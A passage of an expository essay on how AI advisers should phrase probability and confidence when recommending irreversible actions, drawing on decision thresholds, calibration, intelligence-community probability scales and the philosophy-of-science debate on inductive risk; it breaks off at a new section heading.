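# How AI systems should phrase uncertainty when recommending irreversible actions

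## What a recommendation under uncertainty tells its reader

Advice under uncertainty is advice given without knowing how things will turn out. Doctors, engineers and intelligence analysts give it as part of their work. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now give it to anyone who asks, and like any other adviser they have to convey how far a person should rely on it. Poor wording does little harm when the person can back out. Someone who has an organ removed, wipes the only copy of a record or launches a military operation on bad advice cannot undo the action, even if they discover the mistake the next day.

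Whether that fact should change how an AI adviser words its doubt is an open design question. In the 27 October version of its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for "more explicit expressions of uncertainty" where errors could do serious harm. It also wants models to use conversational phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer requests them. Anyone trying to follow both instructions has to decide whether "more explicit" means stating the same doubt more plainly or sounding more doubtful.

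### Four things in one sentence of advice

Suppose a film archive has scanned its old reels and wants the vault space back. Its rules allow it to destroy the originals if the scans are complete. An AI adviser examines the evidence, estimates a 90% probability that the scans are complete, and writes that they are very likely complete and that the archive can therefore safely destroy the originals.

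That sentence combines four things. The likelihood is how probable the adviser judges an outcome to be, here 90%. Analytic confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the 90% are. The adviser may have compared thousands of reels with their scans frame by frame, or it may have read the scanning contractor's own log. The value of the possible results is how much an empty vault would benefit the archive and how much missing footage would harm it. The recommendation, to destroy or to keep, combines these three. The word "safely" adds a value judgement that the adviser has not defended and may have no basis for.

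Statisticians and psychologists have carefully distinguished likelihood from analytic confidence. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) call doubt about the fact itself direct uncertainty and doubt about the quality of the underlying knowledge indirect uncertainty. If someone flips a coin and covers it, the direct uncertainty about heads is one half. If the coin came from a trickster, it may have two heads, and stating the one half more precisely doesn't address that indirect uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues find the same distinction in court. A forensic expert may testify that a random person's DNA would match the sample once in 10 million cases, but how far to trust that figure depends on the quality of the database and the chance of contamination.

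In *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires American intelligence analysts to explain how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement, but forbids them to state both in the same sentence. It also bars them from shaping an assessment to favour a policy, which keeps the recommendation out of the analysis.

Likelihood and confidence are hard to separate in practice. A research note written in 2019 and released by National Intelligence University (2024) describes them as "separate but not separable", because much the same factors feed both. In the note's invented example, it makes sense to say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not to say with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because poor evidence can't justify near certainty. Senior officials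 had also complained of confusion when both kinds of language appeared together. The distinction is still useful away from the extremes. A coin known to be fair and a stranger's coin may both get a 50% chance of heads, but a minute's inspection could change only the estimate for the stranger's coin by much. Similarly, a 90% estimate that rests on a contractor's log might shift a good deal after an afternoon of checking, which is a reason to check before destroying anything.

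Medicine has had a similar argument about evidence and recommendations. GRADE, which guideline panels use to rate both, treats the quality of evidence and the strength of a recommendation as separate judgements. Guyatt et al. (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, base a recommendation for individual patients on the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences, and they want panels to state which values they relied on. An earlier critique, *The GRADE System for Rating Clinical Guidelines*, accepted that good evidence of a small effect could support only a weak recommendation. But it found a strong recommendation on poor evidence implausible, except perhaps for advice to avoid potent toxins. GRADE's users also discourage strong recommendations on poor evidence, but they allow more exceptions. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations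 based upon low or very low confidence* lists five kinds of situation that may warrant one, all of them cases where the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. That regret depends on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be, so these recommendations rest partly on value judgements.

A verbal probability expression is a word or phrase that conveys how probable something is, such as "likely" or "a small chance". According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), such phrases convey probability only vaguely, but they also convey whether the outcome is good or bad, how severe it is, and what the speaker intends. For example, people speak of a "hope" of recovery but a "risk" of relapse. Teigen also describes a study of New York Times articles in which writers attached numbers to words like "chance" and "likely" much more often than to words like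 "sure" and "confident", which tended to describe the state of someone's knowledge. A reader could reasonably take "It is 90% likely that the scans are complete" as a claim about the scans and "I am 90% sure that the scans are complete" as a claim about the adviser, even though both give the same number.

### Calibration

An adviser's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often its claims turn out to be true. Suppose an adviser says, for each of 100 film collections, that there is a 90% chance the scans are complete. If about 90 sets of scans turn out to be complete, the adviser is calibrated at that level. If only 70 do, it was overconfident. One incomplete set doesn't show overconfidence, because about ten would be expected even from a calibrated adviser.

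The formal version, as given in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), uses two quantities. Let C be the confidence a model states and let Z be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated if

Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C,

that is, if among all answers with stated confidence C, a share C is correct. The case for wanting this is simple enough. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which found current models overconfident on average, points out that users can rely on a stated confidence only if it tracks accuracy, and that an autonomous system needs the same thing to know when it is too unsure to act.

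To be useful, a calibrated adviser must also discriminate, which in the technical sense means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 collections have complete scans, an adviser that says 90% for every collection is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one from another. A better adviser might say 99% for 800 of them, of which 792 are complete, and 54% for the other 200, of which 108 are complete. Both advisers are calibrated, but only the second discriminates, and an archive about to do something drastic needs an adviser that does both. If an adviser uses words such as "very likely", people have to decide what number the phrase stands for before they can check whether it is calibrated.

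### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them takes far more money or effort than the action did. The second condition makes irreversibility a matter of degree, and two papers from November 2026 give ways to grade it. Both are mainly about AI agents, which take actions instead of recommending them, but the same grading also applies to recommended actions.

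*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes. The table lists the classes with invented examples from the archive.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Listing the reels |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen altered | Renaming scan files after saving the old names |
| Compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Destroying a reel when another archive will lend its copy for a fixed fee |
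| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Giving up the only key to a shared vault |
| Irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Destroying the only copy |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person acting must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore cannot undo a disclosure. An undo button is also weak evidence that an action can be fully reversed. In all eight of their file tests where a colleague had made later edits, restoring a saved copy erased those edits. Applying the classes also takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings, mostly by approving proposals from an AI system, 75 stayed the same and 67 went up.

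Whether an action can be reversed is a separate question from how much harm it does. Shredding a duplicate newsreel is final but hardly matters. A bank can unfreeze an account it froze by mistake, but the owner may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) measures reversibility by the cost of getting back. In its example of a shopping agent, every step costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart is easy to reverse because one step always restores the earlier position. Placing an order also costs 1, but if the item has shipped, getting back to a full cart means returning it, searching again and adding it again, at a total cost of 12. That is the best case, and the worst case has no upper limit because the product may go out of stock each time the agent tries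 to add it. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish a low-cost way back that may work from a guaranteed limit on the cost, and suggest that an agent without an acceptable guarantee ask a human first. The same caution applies to advice such as "You can always return it", which describes only the good case.

### The action threshold

How sure should the archive be before it destroys the reels? Let p be the probability that the scans are complete. Let G be what the archive gains by destroying the reels if they are complete, and L what it loses by destroying them if they are not, both compared with keeping the reels. Destroying them brings G with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so on average it is at least as good as keeping them when

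pG − (1 − p)L ≥ 0.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(G + L) ≥ L, and therefore

p ≥ L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which acting is no worse than holding back. Doctors have known it for decades through the work of Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This is the same formula, with B in place of G and H in place of L. It is also a simple case of Bayesian decision theory. As *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains, that theory assigns a loss to every pairing of an action with a state of the patient and picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

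Thresholds vary widely in practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable, but the same doctor would want to be close to certain before starting toxic chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. The advice about potent toxins also fits this pattern. Someone who gives up a suspect substance usually loses little if the suspicion is wrong, so L is small and a modest probability of harm is enough to justify giving it up.

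Suppose the benefit of emptying the vault is G = 1. In the first case, another institution holds a second copy of the films. If the scans turn out to have gaps, the archive must borrow that copy and scan it again, a loss of L = 2. The threshold is therefore 2/3, or 67%. The adviser's 90% is above that, and the expected result of destroying the reels is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Because this is greater than zero, the advice is to destroy them.

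If the reels are instead the only copy, discarding them permanently loses any footage missing from the scans, and the archive puts that loss at L = 30. The threshold rises to 30/31, about 97%, and the expected result of discarding the reels falls to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 30 = −2.1, so the adviser recommends keeping them. Its confidence is still 90%, because the evidence is the same. At that confidence, the recommendation changes from discarding to keeping once the loss exceeds nine times the gain.

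L accounts for irreversibility and for the option value of waiting, which is what the archive gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more. Neither affects whether the scans are complete. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the classic formula assumes this independence between probabilities and values, and they warn of double counting where the assumption fails. An adviser could also cause double counting. If the loss is 5, the threshold is 83%. Suppose the adviser lowers its estimate from 90% to 70% because the films are precious, and the archive then compares 70% with 83%. The films' value is then counted twice, and the archive keeps reels that it should have destroyed.

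That argument assumes that the reader works out a threshold. Many people will read "very likely" as permission, whatever they stand to lose, and a more guarded phrase might prevent a disaster for them. The adviser also may not know whether there is a second copy, and the sizes of G and L are for the archive to judge. If the adviser is equally confident, at 90%, for the archive with a spare and the archive with the only copy, what should it write to the second one?

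One approach is to use a fixed scale, on which "very likely" means the same range of probabilities whatever the stakes, and let the reader weigh the consequences. Another is to use more cautious words as the stakes rise, so an archive with the only copy gets a more guarded sentence than another archive with the same scans. A third is to give both archives the same probability but opposite recommendations, and to change the accompanying text, such as the explanation of the consequences of a mistake and what to check before acting.

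## One fixed scale whatever the stakes: the intelligence agencies' rule

On a fixed scale, an adviser who is 90% sure uses the same words for the archive with a spare copy as for the archive with the only copy. American intelligence analysts have argued about such scales since the 1950s and now have to use one. They write for people who order invasions and raids, so their experience is directly relevant to advice about irreversible actions.

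### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates finished a paper on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. The office concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the text, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

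Kent then put the question to the rest of the board. The lowest odds anyone gave were about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the others spread in between, though all of them had agreed to the sentence. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether five months of agreed texts had hidden the same kind of disagreement.

The attack never came, but that doesn't show which board member was right. An event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three. The wording was loose enough that the board could have defended it whatever Moscow did.

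Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, set out to give the words fixed values. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, then saw that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and settled on five bands:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
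- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

They kept "possible" for things on which an analyst could put no odds, and they banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility". Kent also wanted readers to think about both sides of an estimate. If analysts wrote that Fidel Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, they meant that the odds were three to one against it, which left about one chance in four that he would try.

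Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" resisted. One accused him of giving ordinary language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer fixes it. Kent said he deplored this argument but admitted it was true. He gave up hope of printing the table in the back of every estimate and spent the next decade winning over colleagues one at a time.

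In a footnote, Kent considered a 30% chance that something important is true. Under the table, an analyst would write "improbable", which Kent thought would probably sound far more dismissive than the analyst intended. He noted that there were many ways around the problem, all of which took a few more words. He didn't suggest moving 30% into a different band when the stakes were high.

### The 1976 trial of percentages

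If words cause this much trouble, analysts could write numbers instead. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency tried that in 1976. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the attempt, drawing on declassified files and interviews. The title comes from General Samuel Wilson, who ran the agency from May 1976 and thought analysts should be able to use numbers if weather forecasters could. Senior defence officials, especially the deputy secretary, Robert Ellsworth, had complained for some time about phrases such as "it is believed".

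From January 1976 analysts put percentages into selected reports, along with a letter for their confidence in the source material: A for high, B for medium and C for low. At the end of the trial the agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most respondents favoured the percentages and said they increased their confidence in the agency's judgements. Few liked the letters. In July the agency began to put a percentage on every major judgement in its notices on current events, and it dropped the letters.

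That survey is weak evidence that the percentages worked. Only one reader in six answered, and they reported what they liked. Nobody tested whether they understood the forecasts better or made better decisions. Greater confidence in a report is an improvement only if the confidence is warranted.

The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably, in some form, for two more years. Marchio found no document that explains why it stopped. He gives most weight to the departure of its sponsors, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. There was also little demand for it. In a CIA study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, nobody cited the numerical scales as an example to follow. Some analysts who took part worried that a percentage made a hunch look like a measurement. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, blamed poor training and a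 failure to keep track of which judgements came true.

Mathis's last complaint matters most for judging the trial. An agency that never checks its 70% forecasts against events can't know whether about 70% of them come true, so we can learn little from the trial's end about whether using percentages is a good idea.

### Directive 203

The agencies returned to the problem after the attacks of September 2001 and the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. *Analytic Standards*, Intelligence Community Directive 203 of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), dates in its present form from January 2015, with technical amendments since. Analysts who state a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms.

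| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of terms. If they do, they must add a disclaimer saying that the terms indicate the same assessment of probability.

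Besides choosing a band, analysts should note what causes the uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and explain how far the judgement depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should identify indicators that would change the judgement. They do not state their confidence in the evidence in the same sentence as the likelihood.

An AI adviser that followed the directive would tell the archive that the scans are very likely complete. In a separate sentence, it would say it has moderate confidence in this judgement because most of the evidence is the contractor's own log. It would state its assumption that the log lists every reel in the vault, and it might add that comparing 50 reels with their scans, frame by frame, could change the estimate considerably. It would write the same paragraph for the archive with the spare copy.

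### Trouble with confidence levels

The National Intelligence University study that ODNI released in 2024 traces the rule about separate sentences back to the 1950s, when analysts used confidence to mean the margin of error around an estimated number. Kent's essay has nothing on the subject. The first version of the directive, in 2007, required analysts to give a level of confidence but didn't define one. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about when to use each one. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources. Some also counted assumptions, or considered how hard the question was and whether someone might be deceiving them.

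In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered that the most senior products state probability and confidence separately, because senior readers had complained. ODNI extended the rule to all agencies in 2015. According to the study, the confusion continued, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most products. The study sets out four options (improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or change nothing) and leaves the choice to its readers. If nearly every judgement carries "moderate confidence", the phrase can't help an archive decide whether to check the scans again.

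The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) requires British analysts to give more detail. They base their confidence rating on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then state where the remaining doubt comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Someone about to take an irreversible action can use that statement to decide what to find out first.

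Another proposal builds confidence into the probability itself, so the reader gets one number. Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, written at the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, starts from the base rate, meaning how often the event happened in comparable cases. The analyst's own estimate counts as a proposed departure from that rate, and analytic confidence governs how large a departure is justified. Suppose that 70% of similar scanning projects were complete and the adviser's own look at the evidence suggests 95%. The final figure stays near 70% if the evidence is weak and moves towards 95% if it is strong. An adviser using this method might well give a lower probability after a hasty inspection than after a careful one, but would have no reason to give a lower one because the films were irreplaceable.

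### "Likely" on four scales

Other institutions also use fixed scales, but they assign different probability ranges to their terms. British Defence Intelligence developed a yardstick in the early 2000s, and the UK's intelligence assessment community now uses an updated version. The UK government notes that Defence Intelligence has used this vocabulary publicly in its regular Twitter assessments of the war in Ukraine. NATO added a five-band scale to its intelligence doctrine in 2016. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' (2010) *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The NATO figures below are as Teigen reproduces them.

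| Scale | "Likely" | Next term up |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 203 | 55–80% | very likely, 80–95% |
| UK yardstick | about 55–75% | highly likely, about 80–90% |
| NATO | 60–90% | highly likely, more than 90% |
| IPCC | 66–100% | very likely, 90–100% |

US intelligence agencies call an 85% chance "very likely" and British agencies call it "highly likely", but NATO and the IPCC call it only "likely". A 58% chance is "likely" on the US and British scales, an "even chance" on NATO's and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's bands also overlap. A 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", so "likely" sets a minimum but no maximum. British officials call the band from 40% to just under 50% a "realistic possibility", although Kent would have objected to the adjective.

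A language model learns from text that uses each of these scales, but far more of its training text uses none of them. Anyone who tells a model to use a fixed scale therefore has to choose one and show the scale to the reader.

The probability range for each term stays the same whatever the consequences. On Directive 203's scale, a 70% chance that a convoy will arrive late and a 70% chance that a government will use a nuclear weapon are both "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues also kept the IPCC's ranges fixed, although they cite evidence that readers interpret such terms differently depending on the consequences they perceive.

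These institutions do respond to high stakes by telling the reader more. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on improbable outcomes at the edges of a forecast, which can matter greatly when they are large, lasting or irreversible. ODNI considers it particularly important to discuss alternatives when an improbable event could have a large impact. In 2005, American estimates began to carry an explanatory text box, reprinted by Marchio, that reserves phrases such as "we cannot rule out" for unlikely or remote events whose consequences make them worth mentioning. A grave outcome is thus reported when a trivial one would not be, but its probability still determines its band.

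"We cannot rule out" is a poor phrase for an AI adviser to use. If the adviser writes "We cannot rule out that footage is missing", the archive can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 15%, which it has to know before it can decide.

### Reasons to keep the words fixed

Kent wanted a fixed scale because writers and readers need a common meaning for each term. His own board had agreed on a sentence but not on what it meant, which he discovered only when he asked the members for numbers. If the meaning of "likely" also depended on the stakes, a reader would have to guess how serious the writer thought the matter was before working out the probability. Two readers who judged the stakes differently would infer different probabilities from the same sentence.

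A scale creates a common meaning only if people use it consistently, and often they don't. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts used a wide variety of expressions, left out some of the standard ones and might use others in non-standard ways. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* recalls that only a tiny percentage of thousands of assessments used the directive's framework. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three special reports by the IPCC, notes similar criticism in climate science, that authors applied the panel's language inconsistently and that the lines between its scales remain unclear. Readers also have to know the scale, and according to Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, organisations have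 tested only a few of these vocabularies. Experiments on how people read the directive's terms give mixed support for the idea that printing a definition is enough.

An AI system might keep to the scale more consistently than analysts do, because a developer can check every answer for terms outside it, which no editor could do for a whole intelligence service. Consistent wording still wouldn't help a reader who has never seen the scale.

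Fixed words also make it possible to score forecasts. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. When the Soviet attack did not come, the board member who had thought 20% would have scored 0.04 and the one who had thought 80% would have scored 0.64. The sentence they both signed could not be scored because its wording had no fixed probability.

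Bands of probability are coarser than exact numbers, but readers can still use them to check an adviser's calibration. Suppose an adviser is 90% sure that the scans are complete for each of 200 collections, half of which are the only copies. On the directive's scale, it writes "very likely" (80–95%) every time. If it is calibrated, about 180 sets of scans, or 90%, will turn out to be complete, which is within the band. Now suppose it softens its wording to "likely" (55–80%) for the 100 irreplaceable collections. About 90 of those sets will be complete, well above the band. The adviser would then seem to underestimate its own accuracy, and anyone checking the record couldn't tell whether it had misjudged the evidence or toned down its words on purpose.

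A fixed scale also leaves the decision-maker to weigh the consequences. An analyst who words a forecast more timidly because a war might follow has made part of the president's decision without telling him. If the president then adds his own caution, the stakes are counted twice, as described earlier. Kent noticed a small case of this mixing of odds and stakes in his colleagues' prose. When they wrote that a country was willing "to risk" something, they merged two estimates that the country must have made: how likely a bad outcome was and how unacceptable it would be.

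Intelligence analysts describe the situation and leave the choice of policy to others, but this division of labour is less clear for an AI adviser. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to destroy the reels wants a recommendation as well as a probability, and a scale for probability words covers only the probability.

### Three decisions that nobody could take back

In early 1961 John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff about a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Castro. They told him it had a "fair chance" of success. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* describes a workshop at which Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked participants to put a number on that phrase. Their answers ran from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the man who wrote the words had meant odds of three to one against, or 25%.

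The workshop was a teaching exercise, and its participants hadn't read the military assessment around the phrase. Still, a gap between 25% and 60% is large enough to reverse a decision, and a shared scale would probably have closed most of it, since 25% is "unlikely" under Directive 203. It is much harder to show that the phrase caused the landing at the Bay of Pigs. The Chiefs were assessing an earlier version of the plan, and Kennedy later had the landing site moved and cut back the air strikes. With better wording, he would have known what his advisers thought of the first plan, but he might have gone ahead anyway.

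The October 2002 estimate on Iraq failed differently. It stated outright that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and expressed high confidence that Iraq's weapons programmes were continuing. The National Intelligence University study points out that the estimate didn't explain its confidence language. The American-led invasion followed in March 2003, and searchers found no stockpiles of these weapons. A presidential commission reported in 2005, in a passage Marchio quotes, that analysts had failed to "adequately state the basis for" their most critical judgements or the assumptions beneath them.

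Directive 203 would have changed the wording of that estimate to something like "Iraq almost certainly has chemical weapons," which at least leaves room for error. But the analysts believed what they wrote, and a scale for expressing likelihood doesn't correct a mistaken belief. The requirement to explain the evidence would have helped more. Most of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who turned out to have made it up. A reader who knew how much depended on him could have asked for another source before going to war. Even then, no one can say that a better estimate would have stopped the invasion, because the administration had other reasons for wanting it.

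In the spring of 2011, Barack Obama's advisers used numbers to estimate how likely it was that the man in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, was Osama bin Laden. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) reports that the estimates ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and that Obama found the discussion confusing. He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there.

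The advisers' percentages revealed a disagreement that a single agreed phrase could have hidden, as "serious possibility" had in 1951, but didn't resolve it. By the threshold formula, acting is worthwhile as long as the loss from being wrong is no more than p/(1 − p) times the gain from being right. At 40% the loss can be at most two thirds of the gain, at 50% it can equal the gain, and at 95% it can be 19 times as large. The advisers therefore differed widely on how large a loss the evidence could justify risking. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a set of differing estimates can always be reduced to one figure, and that a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far that figure might move if new information arrived. That would have been useful to a president who could still order more surveillance. The raid's success doesn't prove that the 95% estimate was right, just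 as peace in Yugoslavia didn't prove that the 20% estimate was right.

### What broad bands hide

Critics object that a fixed scale leads people to under-react to grave risks. A simpler, arithmetical objection is that whenever the threshold for acting falls inside the range of probabilities a phrase covers, that phrase describes both cases in which the reader should act and cases in which they should not.

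The archive whose loss from a mistake is five times its gain has a threshold of 83%. Under Directive 203, "very likely" covers everything from 80% to 95%, so an adviser would use it at both 81%, where destroying the reels would lose the archive 0.14 on average, and 94%, where it would gain 0.64. The same problem arises at the top of the scale with "almost certain" when the only copy is at stake and the threshold is about 97%. Destroying the reels would then lose the archive 0.55 on average at 95% and gain it 0.69 at 99%. The IPCC's "likely" is wider still, running from 66% to 100%, so it includes both of these thresholds and the 67% threshold of the archive with a spare copy.

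Irreversible actions make this worse because the probability of success needed to justify them is often high. The chance of being wrong matters most near the top of the scale, where it falls from one in 20 at 95% to one in 100 at 99%. If a mistake would do 999 times as much harm as success would do good, the threshold for acting is 99.9%, and Directive 203 has no term for probabilities above 99%.

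The former analyst in The Cipher Brief instead wants to replace the seven bands with four broader ones, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But only the outermost bands are that narrow, and "likely" already spans 25 points. Four bands might suit a quick phone call about an election abroad, but they would give even less information to someone deciding whether to destroy the only copy of a film.

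Giving probabilities as numbers would remove much of the difficulty. When there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full distribution or a range such as 90–95%, without the standard terms. A 2011 National Research Council report, cited by Marchio, urged American agencies to attach numerical probabilities whenever possible. The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. That is a fair worry about a single figure but less so about a range, and the UK yardstick already gives every term a range.

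Using a number doesn't break the rule either. The agencies fixed the link between words and probabilities, and a fixed scale can still be fine-grained. An adviser that writes "very likely, about 90%" to every archive uses the same scale for all of them, and an archive with a threshold of 83% can see that 90% is enough.

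## More cautious wording as the stakes rise

The archive with the only copy would lose far more from bad advice than the archive with a spare. Some philosophers think speakers must consider such differences before asserting anything, and some language researchers want AI models to adapt their wording to the listener's situation. An AI adviser that followed them might tell the archive with a spare that its scans are complete, but tell the archive with the only copy that its scans are probably complete, even though it has the same evidence about both.

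### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

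Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they set a significance level. At the 5% level, they accept that when there is no effect, they will still report one about 5% of the time. Rudner quotes a textbook author who found "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

Under his argument, the adviser should word the conclusion differently for the two archives. The adviser is 90% sure that the scans are complete. That is above the 67% threshold for the archive with a spare copy, so the adviser can accept the hypothesis and write "The scans are complete." The threshold for the archive with the only copy is 97%, so the adviser has to write something weaker there. These thresholds are calculated in the same way as the action threshold, with asserting in place of acting.

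Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, revived the argument using the philosopher Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk", the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She added a moral reason for considering this risk, which is that people treat scientists as authorities and act on what they affirm. If scientists could ignore the foreseeable harm from their errors, they would escape a responsibility that everyone else has. The same reasoning applies to a company whose chatbot answers "yes" to people who will act on the answer.

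Douglas gives values a limited role. Wanting the scans to be complete, or wanting to protect the films, is not evidence about whether footage is missing. The consequences of an error affect only how much evidence is enough. When an error is extremely unlikely, she thinks there is little point in considering its consequences.

### Reporting the odds instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from this argument. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, he argued, scientists should stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to a child and a vet might give to a pet monkey. A probability of purity that is high enough for the monkey may be too low for the child, so no single verdict suits both. Adopting the strictest standard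 would be wrong for every less demanding use. But the doctor and the vet can both use the same probability, since each knows how bad a mistake would be in their own case.

Jeffrey also mentioned another solution, that the scientist could make a separate decision for each use. That is hardly practical for a journal article, but a chatbot answers one person at a time and can ask what the answer is for. His objection to verdicts is therefore weaker when an AI adviser has been told which archive it is advising. The objection becomes stronger again once someone passes the answer on. A curator whose archive has a spare copy might be told "The scans are complete" and paste that into an email to a colleague who has no spare. "There is a 90% chance that the scans are complete" would mean the same to both of them.

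Rudner anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so has already decided that the evidence for that value is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypothesis, including that one. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

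The stakes should affect when someone stops checking and writes down a number. An error of a few points around 90% doesn't change the advice when there is a spare copy, but the difference between 96% and 98% reverses it when the only copy is at risk. Higher stakes are therefore a reason to check for longer or to give a range, but not to report 80% when the evidence supports 90%.

Douglas shows that value judgements can also affect the evidence, before anyone calculates a probability. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Experts re-examined the same slides of liver tissue in 1980 and 1990, and each examination produced a different count of tumours. In 1990 seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the slides, so they voted and counted four votes as a consensus. Dioxin looks safer if pathologists count doubtful slides as healthy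 than if they count them as cancerous.

The archive's adviser faces a similar choice if two frames of a reel are unreadable, because its 90% figure depends on whether it counts that scan as complete. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make. An adviser can do this in one sentence: "I have counted a scan as complete if it is missing less than a second of film."

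The choice of format can also require a judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. For example, on the fixed scale in Directive 203, "very likely" and "almost certain" meet at 95%, so an adviser whose estimate lies somewhere between 93% and 97% has to choose between them. It might reasonably choose the term that would do less harm if wrong. This is a good argument for letting stakes affect a probability word, but it covers only borderline cases, and an adviser that is free to write "93–97%" doesn't have to choose.

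### What Hannah knows about the bank

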